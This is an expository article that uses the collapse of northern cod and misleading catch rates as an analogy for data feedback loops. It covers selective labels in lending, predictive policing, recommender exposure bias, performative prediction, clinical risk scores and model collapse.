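Hutchings and Myers considered reliance on commercial catch rates one of two main reasons for the overfishing between 1977 and 1991, and Walters and Maguire (1996) counted it among the main lessons of the collapse. Both pairs objected to the assumption that the catch rate was proportional to the stock. Hutchings and Myers had instead fitted the power curve and found an exponent between 0.4 and 0.5, similar to the value for California's kelp bass. Walters and Maguire relied on this result.

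Murphy and Shelton replied that the curve was an artifact of combining data from two fleets. Most of the fishing was foreign before 1977 and Canadian afterwards, and the later catch rates changed more for a given change in the stock. A single curve through both sets of points fits neither fleet well. The assessors had made a similar mistake by splicing the two series together from 1982 to 1984, which Murphy and Shelton admit was a bad idea.

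For the Canadian period, they found that the catch rate stayed roughly proportional to the stock until 1988. The worst exceptions were 1985 and 1986, when the catch rate rose although the stock had barely changed. In 1989 and 1990 the catch rate was again much too high to be proportional to the stock, which was falling. They accept that high catch rates on small, dense concentrations of fish contributed to the overestimates just before the closure. But they blame the 1987 error mainly on the research survey, since the catch rate had hardly changed from 1985 to 1986.

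Murphy and Shelton both worked for the department whose assessments were under attack, and Murphy had co-written the earlier account by Baird and colleagues. Baird and colleagues said the assessments of the mid-1980s had given catch rates "inappropriate weight", and suspected that the fleet had become more efficient in the first years after 1978. Six years later, Murphy and Shelton saw no strong reason to exclude those years. Their new test also had a weakness, because they compared catch rates with a reconstruction of the stock that depended on the survey and on reported catches, and errors in either would affect the comparison.

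Shelton (2005) returned to the question in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*. He re-estimated the stock's past size from research-vessel data alone and compared the result with estimates that also used catch rates. Catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The survey had its own errors, so this comparison measures only the error that catch rates added, not the total.

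Shelton's result is compatible with hyperaggregation. If Murphy and Shelton are right, the northern cod catch rate followed a nearly straight line for about a decade and then departed from it when the fish crowded together. An assessor who had fitted a curve to the data up to 1988 would have got nearly the same line and been just as wrong in 1989. So the choice of curve may have mattered very little, even though the catch rates were badly misleading at the end.

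Better data would have helped only if it had changed the quota. By 1989 the assessors had found most of their mistake, but the government still allowed nearly twice the catch that its own strategy implied. Lilly and colleagues cite simulations in which this departure from the strategy turned what might have been a severe decline into a collapse. That decision can't be blamed on catch rates, although they may have led to excessive quotas in earlier years and so made the necessary cut more painful.

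### Fishing, natural deaths and missing catches

The survey index fell so abruptly in 1990 and 1991 that the reported catch couldn't account for all the missing fish. Lilly and colleagues set out three possible explanations. The surveys may have overestimated the stock in the late 1980s, in which case the real decline was more gradual. Boats may have caught far more than they reported. Or more cod may have died of natural causes.

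Myers and Cadigan tested whether natural mortality had jumped in early 1991, as many government scientists believed. A survey can overestimate several ages of fish at once if the crew handles the net unusually well that year or the weather helps. The usual analysis ignored this and treated the errors for different ages as independent. Myers and Cadigan instead divided the error into a part specific to each age and a part that all ages shared in a given year. Averaging over ten age groups reduces the variance of the age-specific part to a tenth but leaves that of the shared part unchanged, so ignoring the shared part means counting one odd year as ten independent pieces of evidence.

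When they assumed independent errors, the jump in natural mortality was statistically significant. A version with higher mortality from 1991 onwards also implied that the 1991 population had been three times that of the mid-1980s, which they considered completely unrealistic. When they allowed for shared errors, the model fitted much better and the jump was no longer significant. The estimated fishing mortality rate for older fish was above 1 in 1989 and 1990. At a rate of 1, fishing alone would kill 63% of them in a year.

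They also noted that the ice and cold of 1991 were not unusual compared with 1800 to 1950, when the fishery sustained catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, examined six collapsed Canadian cod stocks and ruled out another common explanation, a shortage of young fish. They detected no shortage, and calculated that they would almost certainly have noticed an overall drop of 20% in the number of young fish.

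The case for fishing as the only cause is weaker than these results suggest. When Myers and Cadigan added data from 1993, they found a significant rise of 0.86 in natural mortality from 1991 onwards. They distrusted it because the 1993 catch data were poor and the model's errors followed a strange pattern. Lilly and colleagues also describe changes that fishing doesn't easily explain. Cod were growing more slowly and were in worse condition, and American plaice, a lightly fished flatfish, went through many of the same changes in the northern part of the area.

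Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) gives natural causes a much larger role. For cod aged five and over, it estimates that natural mortality rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that rate, only about 8% of the fish would survive a year even without fishing. The assessment's model uses data on capelin, a small fish that cod eat and whose own population collapsed in 1991. It also allows for unreported catches, which earlier models generally did not. A model that treats the catch records as complete will count any unreported catch as natural deaths, and Hutchings and Ferguson thought that unreported inshore catches might have trebled by the end of the 1980s.

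The new estimate conflicts less with Myers and Cadigan than it first appears. They were testing for a brief jump in early 1991. The 2026 assessment puts the peak later, which is closer to the result they obtained with the 1993 data and set aside. It also estimates that fishing killed more cod than natural causes for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Heavy fishing can therefore explain how the stock became so depleted, and high natural mortality can help explain why the survey index kept falling until 1994 even with the Canadian fishery closed. The department says it does not fully understand what caused the large changes in natural mortality.

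None of these explanations requires the catch rates to have been misleading, so the collapse is poor evidence of how much harm biased data can do. Overestimates from catch rates, a freak survey result, the government's decision in 1989 and a rise in natural deaths all pushed the stock toward collapse within a few years, and nobody can rerun the fishery with one of them removed. Rose and Kulka could establish only that catch rates in a large, carefully kept set of records stayed high while most of the fish disappeared. The shrinking area of the hauls was a clue, but surveys were needed to check whether the water the boats had left was empty.

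Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 70% chance that it was in the department's "Healthy Zone". Gaps in the survey, conflicting tag data and lower official thresholds make that status less certain. The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, and the department's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* sets a quota of 59,000 tonnes for the 2026–27 season.

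## Models that decide which cases are recorded

The cod trawlers' records were misleading because they covered only the water where the boats fished. A model that approves loans or chooses which videos to show can leave records with the same flaw, because its choices determine which outcomes are recorded. This can happen even if the people it makes decisions about don't change.

### Selective labels

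Let X stand for what a lender knows about an applicant, D for its decision (1 if it makes the loan, 0 if it refuses) and Y for the outcome (1 if the borrower defaults, 0 if not). Labels are selective when the log contains Y only for cases where D = 1. The default rate among all applicants is a weighted average of two rates:

P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

The vertical bar means "among cases where". The log supplies every term except the last, the rate at which refused applicants would have defaulted if they had received loans. The log also isn't enough to calculate a model's accuracy, because it can't show how often the model was right about refused applicants.

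Whether approved applicants are a good guide to refused ones depends on how the lender chose whom to approve. If it held a lottery, the two groups would default at about the same rate. If it looked only at the application form, an approved applicant and a refused one with identical forms would be equally likely to default, so the lender could learn about one from the other. But this works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, a condition called overlap. A model that approves everyone above a cutoff score and nobody below it leaves no overlap, because no refused applicant has the same form as an approved one. Comparing applicants with identical forms also doesn't work if the lender used information that it left out of the data. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who reject applicants with a county court judgment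 after the model has approved them.

Medical researchers described this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. Begg and Greenes wrote about it in 1983 as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only patients with a positive screening test go on to a definitive examination, the test will seem to miss nobody, because the people it missed never had the examination.

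Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the machine-learning version in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In bail, one of their examples, a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Their method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter one releases 800 of a similar 1,000. A researcher can remove the 100 defendants a model rates as riskiest from the lenient judge's 900, then compare how many of the remaining 800 failed to appear with how many of the strict judge's 800 did. But the method can't test a model that would release someone even the lenient judge detained.

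### A default rate that stays at 4%

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications a year and approves everyone whose predicted risk of default is below a fixed cutoff. In the first year it approves 60%. In the second year a recession hits, fewer applicants fall below the cutoff, and the lender approves only 30%. Because the cutoff hasn't changed, the approved borrowers are about as safe as before, and 4% of them default in both years.

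| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Defaults | 240 | 120 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 4% | 4% |
| Lowest possible rate among all applicants | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Highest possible rate among all applicants | 42.4% | 71.2% |

This matches range contraction, in which boats follow a shrinking stock and catch as much per haul as before. Here the safe applicants fell from 60% of the pool to 30%, but the lender kept lending to them, so each loan was as safe as before. The approval rate would have shown the change, much as the shrinking area of the trawlers' hauls was a clue to the decline of northern cod.

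The approval rate isn't a good measure of how much the pool worsened. Suppose that in each year half of the refused applicants would have repaid. The number of applicants who would repay then falls from 7,760 to 6,380, or 18%, while the approval rate falls by half. As an index of good borrowers, the approval rate shows hyperdepletion because it falls faster than their number, and the repayment rate shows hyperstability because it stays at 96%. The approval rate also depends on the lender's own rules. A stricter cutoff would lower it even if the applicants were the same, and if a lender made 4,000 loans every year regardless of who applied, its approval rate would change only when the number of applications did.

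The last two rows of the table show how uncertain the whole pool's default rate is when only the log is available. The lower figure assumes that no refused applicant would have defaulted, and the higher one assumes that all of them would have. The gap between the two equals the share of applicants the lender refused, so it grew from 40 to 70 percentage points as the lender became more selective.

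*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes 9,780 applications for consumer credit at a German bank. Of the 4,000 applicants the bank accepted, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. Because there are no repayment records for the rejected applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 61% without further assumptions. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires information from outside the repayment records.

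Several papers from 2026 work with such ranges instead of guessing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer by assuming overlap and no unrecorded influence on who was selected. Without those assumptions, it obtains a range, and only for some measures of error. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range for the average loss in the worst cases, then ranks groups of missing outcomes by how much uncertainty recording each group would remove for its cost. A lender could use this ranking to decide where to collect more data.

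### How much harm it does in lending

Selective labels can distort both a model's training and the test of whether it works. Kozodoi and colleagues measured these two effects separately. They first simulated applicants whose outcomes they knew, and let a model choose the borrowers whose records would train later models. When the new model was tested on previously accepted applicants, about 1.4% of the loans it approved were bad. When it chose among new applicants, about 21% were bad. Earlier models had already rejected most of the bad risks, so the test data contained few that the new model could approve by mistake.

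Training on accepted applicants did less harm. It raised the rate of bad loans by about 6 percentage points compared with a model trained on all applicants. The model improved from round to round because each round gave it more repayment records, but the loop left a lasting gap between the two models.

Kozodoi and colleagues then used data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some loans at random. Those loans represent the full range of applicants, so the researchers could use them to check each method. When they tested models on accepted applicants only, a standard measure of how well the models ranked risk was typically off by 0.12, a large error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. But correcting the training data made only a modest difference. A model that ignored refused applicants had a bad-loan rate of 23.9% on the random sample, and the researchers'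 own correction, the best of nine, reduced it to 22.1%. Five of the nine ranked below making no correction.

This is the best evidence here that the loop may be weaker than people fear, at least for training. But it comes from one lender, and the gain from an imperfect correction doesn't measure the full harm. The same correction recovered only about a quarter of the loss in the simulation, so the loss at Monedo could have been well over 1.8 points.

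Selective labels can also make very different models look equally good. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studied predictions of whether patients would recover after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions for the others differed drastically. Test scores would therefore have been little help in choosing a model for those other patients. A follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), asked medical experts to judge what would have happened to such patients if life support had continued. These judgments add information, but they may contain the same errors as the decisions to withdraw life support.

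### What happens when the lender retrains

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on approved cases can produce a model as far from the right one as its settings allow, even if applicants don't react to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to a type coded −1, and the rest to a type coded +1. The model has one setting, θ, which can't be negative, and approves an applicant if θ times the code is at least zero.

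With complete data, the best value of θ is 0, and the lender approves everyone. If the lender starts with any positive θ, it approves only the +1 group. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model estimates that the refused majority have a 0.7% chance of repaying. The lender keeps turning away 90% of its good customers, and its log contains no defaults that would suggest a mistake.

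The example is deliberately crude, because its model has only one setting and can't give both groups a high score. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Again, a model trained only on approved applicants ended up further from the model trained on complete data than a model trained with their method did. Adding records from earlier rounds barely helped. Loans also changed people's credit scores in this simulation, so selection wasn't the only influence on the result.

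Their method assigns each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates, based on the most similar applicants the lender has ever approved. By the end, the average range for refused applicants was 16% to 24%. To calculate these ranges, the lender has to know how quickly the repayment rate can change as applicants become less alike. A lender with a strict cutoff can't learn this from approved applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants approved at random.

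In an older practice called reject inference, lenders assign assumed outcomes to the applicants they refused and train on those as well. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that found this can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while recall collapses. Recall here is the share of actual defaulters that a model identifies. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts no defaults is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. A lender that tracks only accuracy could therefore conclude that reject inference is working when its model has stopped identifying defaulters.

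### Patrols that find crime where they go

Police records have a similar weakness because officers discover some crimes only when they are sent to look. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction system, to records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that people used drugs in most parts of the city, but police had recorded drug crimes mainly in a few neighborhoods, and the algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighborhoods. When the study simulated patrols that raised recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the places it was already targeting.

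In 2018 Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained this with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Two neighborhoods, A and B, share one patrol, and an urn contains a ball for each past incident, marked with the neighborhood where it happened. Each day works as follows:

1. The system draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the neighborhood marked on it, and puts the ball back.
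2. The patrol finds an incident with a fixed probability that represents the neighborhood's crime rate.
3. If it finds one, the system adds another ball for that neighborhood.

Suppose crime is equally common in both neighborhoods, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. A gets 60% of the patrols on average, so it produces 60% of the discovered crimes, and its expected share of the urn stays at 60%. The actual share drifts at first and then settles at a level that depends on the starting numbers and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball for each neighborhood, any final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, even though the crime rates are equal.

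If a patrol has a 0.6 chance of finding crime in area A and a 0.5 chance in area B, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 55% of them to A. In the urn model, A's share instead approaches 100%, because a visit to A adds more balls on average than a visit to B, and the extra balls make later visits to A more likely.

"Runaway" can be misleading here, because the drift may be extremely slow. Ignoring random variation, an urn that starts with 50 balls for each neighborhood needs about 30 million finds before A's share reaches 90% if the chance of a find in B is 0.5, but only about 1,400 if that chance is 0.2. The more widely crime rates differ, the more harm the loop does. A system that always sends patrols to the highest-scoring neighborhood, rather than drawing at random, could concentrate them much sooner.

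Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the patrol is. Suppose their reports add an average of 0.3 balls a day for A and 0.25 for B, in proportion to the crime rates of 0.6 and 0.5. A's share then settles at about 59%, close to the correct 55%. With a fifth as many reports, it settles at about 73%. Reports therefore weaken the loop but don't remove it, as Ensign and colleagues also concluded. Data on crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary, should have less of this bias than data on drug offenses, although residents of some neighborhoods may be less willing to call the police.

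The correction discards a larger share of the incidents found in the neighborhood that gets more patrols. With two neighborhoods, the system keeps an incident found in A with a probability equal to B's share of the balls in the urn, and one found in B with a probability equal to A's share. Suppose A has 90% of the balls. On an average day, the patrol finds 0.54 incidents in A, and the system keeps a tenth of them, or 0.054. The patrol finds 0.05 in B, and the system keeps nine-tenths, or 0.045. The kept incidents are in a ratio of 6 to 5, the same as the crime rates, so A's share of the balls moves back toward 55%.

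This is a simple form of reweighting, and it works only because the probability of each visit is known. It discards 83% of the finds in this example, and it can't help if one neighborhood gets no patrols. It also assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in either place. If officers notice more in A because people there spend more time on the street, the corrected system will still send too many patrols to A. The fisheries equivalent is a difference in catchability between the two grounds.

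Boats deplete the places they visit, so catches there eventually fall and the fleet has a reason to move. The urn model lacks this effect because its crime rate stays the same however often patrols visit. Real patrols may deter crime, and Pagan, Baumann and colleagues describe a model in which incidents decrease where inspectors go and increase where they don't. In that model, what inspectors find could lead them away from places they had visited often.

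### Recommendations and the clicks they collect

People can click only on what a recommender system shows them. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) simulated a system that suggests academic papers to cite and repeatedly retrained it on users' responses to its own suggestions. The share of recommended papers from outside the user's field fell over time, but it remained stable when the researchers corrected for each paper's chance of being seen.

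The correction hardly changed the results on two sets of real citation data. The share of relevant papers that appeared in the top 100 recommendations rose from 24.4% to 25.0% in one set and stayed at 6.3% in the other. However, these tests can't show how much the correction helps. Researchers can cite only papers they have come across, so the tests give a system no credit for finding good papers that nobody has noticed.

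The image-sharing site Pinterest had to deal with such loops in a live product. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes a feature that shows images, or "pins", related to the one a user is looking at. The feature accounted for over 40% of everything people saved on the site. An early component boosted pins that had done well before, but position distorted the records of how well they had done, because people click more on whatever comes first.

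The team therefore divided each pin's clicks by the number expected for the positions where the pin had appeared. Suppose the top position usually gets clicks from 10% of viewers and the tenth from 2%. A pin with 80 clicks from 1,000 views at the top scores 0.8, and one with 30 clicks from 1,000 views in tenth place scores 1.5. Fisheries scientists similarly adjust a boat's catch for its gear. Like them, the team could adjust only the records it had. Its formula gave a pin that nobody had seen the same neutral score as a pin that people had seen often and clicked on exactly as much as expected.

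The boost raised engagement, but it also made experiments harder to interpret. If an experimental version did well, its successful pins could spread to the version it was being compared with. The system could also go on recommending a pin indefinitely after the component that first suggested it had stopped doing so. The system rarely considered pins in languages other than English, because most content came from the United States and local pins had few links to popular ones. The team had to generate separate lists of candidates for each region.

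A later machine-learned ranking model increased users' tendency to save and click results by over 30%. But when Liu and colleagues trained new models on logs from the deployed one, the new models couldn't outperform it. The team then began showing random pins on a small share of its traffic to collect better data. The loop became an obstacle only after the large initial improvement, once the logs mostly reflected the choices of the model the team wanted to replace.

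### How this loop differs from others

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops into five kinds according to which part of the process a decision affects, and a single lender could have all five.

| Loop | What the decision changes | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People from groups with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | A loan makes someone more or less able to repay in future |
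| Feature | The recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result of the case | A high interest rate pushes the borrower into default |
| Model | Which cases enter the data | Only approved applicants get a repayment record |

Selective labels cause the model loop, the only one of the five loops that does not change the applicants, their forms or their ability to repay. Performative prediction is a broader term that can cover any of the five. The type of loop affects which remedies are likely to work. A lender that approved a few applicants at random would learn about people it usually refuses, but nothing about those who had stopped applying. A fishing fleet has at least two loops, because its choices determine what enters the logbooks and its nets remove fish.

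Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who didn't get a recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In the feature loop, by contrast, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest, and new data on its members' clicks gradually removed the error.

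The model loop fell between these extremes. The platform recorded a user's interest only if it had recommended the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group and remained poor for the other, but that error eventually faded too. Random variation in users' click histories occasionally lifted someone from the less interested group over the threshold for a recommendation, which let the platform record that person's interest. A lender with a strict cutoff and little random variation in its scores would have very few such records to learn from.

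## Models that change people or write their own training data

Selective labels hide outcomes without changing them, but a fleet's catch also reduces the stock being measured. Many deployed models also change what they measure. A high predicted risk can raise a borrower's interest rate or bring a patient extra care, and either response changes the outcome the model was meant to predict. Language models can also produce the text used to train later models.

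The parallel with fishing has limits. More fishing means fewer fish, at least in the short run, whereas a prediction can make its own outcome more or less likely. Fleets also weigh most of their catch, so the cod assessors could add it back when they estimated earlier stocks. A hospital can't correct its records this way, because nobody can count the emergencies that treatment prevented.

### Stable models and good ones

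Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the standard theory in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes once a model with those settings is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. If D changes with θ, a developer who retrains fits the new model to data that the old one helped create.

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is at an optimal point if it has the lowest average error when each candidate model is tested on the data it would produce.

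Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate, θ, for a group of borrowers, and charges them more interest when θ is higher. Even at the lowest interest rate 4% would default, and the extra interest adds half of whatever the lender predicts:

actual default rate = 0.04 + 0.5 × θ

The lender first predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and 6% do. It retrains and predicts 6%, and 7% default. The next default rates are 7.5% and 7.75%, and the sequence approaches 8%, where the prediction matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing. If the extra interest instead raised the default rate by 1.2 times the prediction, the predictions would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6%. After nine retrainings, the lender would correctly predict that everyone will default.

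Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when θ changes by one unit, which is 0.5 for the first lender and 1.2 for the second. γ sets the minimum steepness with which the error rises as θ moves away from its best value, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as θ or the data change. With squared error, γ and β are both 2 in this example, so the condition is ε < 1. A loop that breaks the condition may still settle, as the second lender's does at 100%, but some never do. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers behave a little like this when they all avoid a road because an app predicts a jam there.

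A stable model can still be bad. The first lender's 8% prediction is accurate, but the lender's own interest rates cause half of the defaults. The average squared error in this example is 0.04 + 0.42 × θ, which is lowest when the lender predicts that nobody will default. That prediction is wrong, since 4% of borrowers still default, but its error is 0.04, compared with about 0.074 at the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when a model has little effect on its data. For this lender, their bound on that distance is 1, the whole range of possible predictions.

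*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains why an optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. Checking that a model is stable takes only the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. A lender that has settled at 8% interest and only retrains its model will not see what happens at low rates.

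Fisheries are a useful comparison because two stable fisheries can land the same catch from stocks of very different sizes. One example, in the standard logistic model of population growth, is a stock that would reach 100,000 tonnes without fishing and whose growth rate is at most 40% a year. If a fleet catches 8% of the fish each year, the stock settles at 80,000 tonnes. If it catches 32%, the stock settles at 20,000. Both fleets land 6,400 tonnes a year, but the second does four times as much fishing and keeps the stock at a fifth of its natural size.

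### When the model's influence is strong

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem covers only models with limited influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can recover useful information even when a model's influence is large. One example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Watch time then depends partly on a video's quality and partly on the prediction.

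Suppose quality contributes 10% and the prediction 90%. Two videos deserve 10 and 5 minutes, but the platform starts by predicting 2 and 12. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 11 rounds the better video has the higher prediction. If the prediction's influence were above 100%, plain retraining would diverge. Hardt proves that retraining still converges with enough regularization, a penalty on large predictions. With the penalty, the ranking comes out right but the predicted minutes don't. A correct ranking may be enough for a video platform, but a lender needs to know the actual default rate.

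The ranking is reliable only if predictions influence every video equally. Hardt's formulas also cover unequal influence. Suppose quality contributes 1 minute to one video and 0.6 to another, and the predictions add 0.5 times their own value to the first and 0.8 times to the second. Watch times then settle at 2 and 3 minutes, so the worse video ranks higher. The result also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of video must keep appearing in the data.

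Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two successive retrainings, as long as nothing else changes. The lender's predictions rose by 2 percentage points and then by 1. The second rise was half the first, so ε is 0.5, and the lender can calculate that only 4% would default at the lowest interest rate. Fisheries scientists use similar reasoning when they remove a known number of fish and measure how far the catch rate falls. If removing 1,000 fish lowers the catch rate by 10%, there were about 10,000 to begin with. A recession would distort the lender's estimate, just as fish swimming in from elsewhere would distort the fisheries estimate.

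### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When a risk score warns doctors about a patient, they try to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when someone fits a new score to patients whose doctors had already responded to the old one.

Suppose patients on a drug have a 40% risk of emergency admission. A high risk score leads their doctors to change the prescription, which cuts the risk to 20%. A new score fitted to the resulting records puts their risk at 20%. If doctors act only on scores above 30%, they stop intervening, the risk returns to 40%, and the next score is high enough that they intervene again. If doctors instead respond in proportion to the score, so that the observed risk is 40% minus half the score, successive scores are 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, and they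 settle at about 27%. That is the correct risk for patients who get the usual response, but it is a third lower than their risk without that response. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updating can make scores either alternate or settle in this way, and they consider both outcomes undesirable.

Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions over the next year for almost the whole population. General practitioners have been able to see version 3 since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018. If version 3 had prompted extra care that kept some people out of hospital, version 4 would underestimate those people's risk. They could then lose that care when version 4 replaced version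 3. The developers suggest showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher, although this makes predictions slightly less accurate.

They describe this as a hazard but don't estimate its size. It may also affect their comparison of the two versions. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4's list included about 4,000 more who later had an emergency admission than version 3's did. Part of that difference could reflect version 3's success, because a patient it flagged looks like a false alarm if a doctor prevented the admission.

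*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in data from King's College Hospital in London. Low hemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat. In the hospital's records, hemoglobin predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age, which nobody can treat, predicted it much better. A hospital that chose its warning signs by their accuracy in old records might drop the ones that were saving lives. But a single measurement might predict poorly for other reasons, so weak prediction alone doesn't prove that treatment works. The paper also cites two trials in which alerts for kidney injury changed what doctors did without improving patients' outcomes. In one of them, 15.6% of patients at non-teaching hospitals died with the alerts, against 8.6% without them.

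A harmful score can also appear to improve. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer center that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone and decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumors, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond best to radiotherapy. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the results might be:

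| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumor, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, is the chance that the model rates a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more people die, which raises the model's AUC because their deaths fit its prediction.

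The center could notice that survival among patients with fast-growing tumors was now 20%, not the 40% the model had predicted. Retraining would remove that discrepancy and leave the harmful policy in place. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and a hospital reserves a form of life support for people above 10%. These patients therefore don't receive it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If life support improves in the meantime, the hospital will have no records showing that the treatment could now save them.

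Solving the clinical problem requires observing patients whose doctors saw no score, which is the purpose of the group set aside in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022). A random sample of treated patients would not be enough, because once treated, they really are at low risk. The fisheries comparison can mislead here, because an independent survey measures the fish that are left but doesn't show how many there would have been without fishing.

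### Helping people and learning from them

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more a model changes people, the less its owner can learn from them about everyone else. The paper's example is a job center in Bavaria that gives training to people who a model predicts are likely to stay unemployed. If the training works, those people find jobs, and the center's records no longer show what would happen to similar people elsewhere in Germany.

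To illustrate the theory, they used a 2% sample of national labor-market records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed characteristic after 14 days. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.3. Random sampling accounted for about 0.01 of that limit and the changed records for 0.29. The limit is large, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have an error of about 0.69 on the same scale.

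In a second exercise, they simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people and assumed that everyone who got it found work. Their upper limit on the error grew as more people received training. That limit is for the worst case, in which the sample fulfills the predictions while the population defies them, so the actual error may not grow in the same way. The 1,816 changes happened after people lost their jobs, and the records didn't include any past predictions that could tie those changes to a model.

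Fisheries have a rough counterpart to this trade-off. Heavy fishing leaves a stock that differs from the one in the early records, but depletion can also be informative when the catch is known, as in the example of the 1,000 fish. Rodemann and colleagues similarly recommend using the first model for new populations, because later models have learned from altered data, and using the altered samples to estimate how strongly people respond.

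### Models trained on generated text

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when generative models are trained repeatedly on model output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare content and later produced repetitive nonsense.

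Random sampling alone can cause the first stage. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, and each model learns the exact frequencies in 1,000 documents written by the model before it. There is a 37% chance that the first set won't contain the phrase, and a phrase that drops out can't return. The phrase has only about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. The phrases that survive become more common, so the total amount of unusual wording stays the same on average. A developer who tracked only that total would see a steady figure while most of the variety disappeared, much as a fleet's catch rate stays steady while the fleet fishes out one ground after another.

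In this experiment, each model's output replaced the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, so a phrase in the original documents can't vanish from the training data. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching 100 times the first model's error after 100 generations. When data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's. Accumulation also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules.

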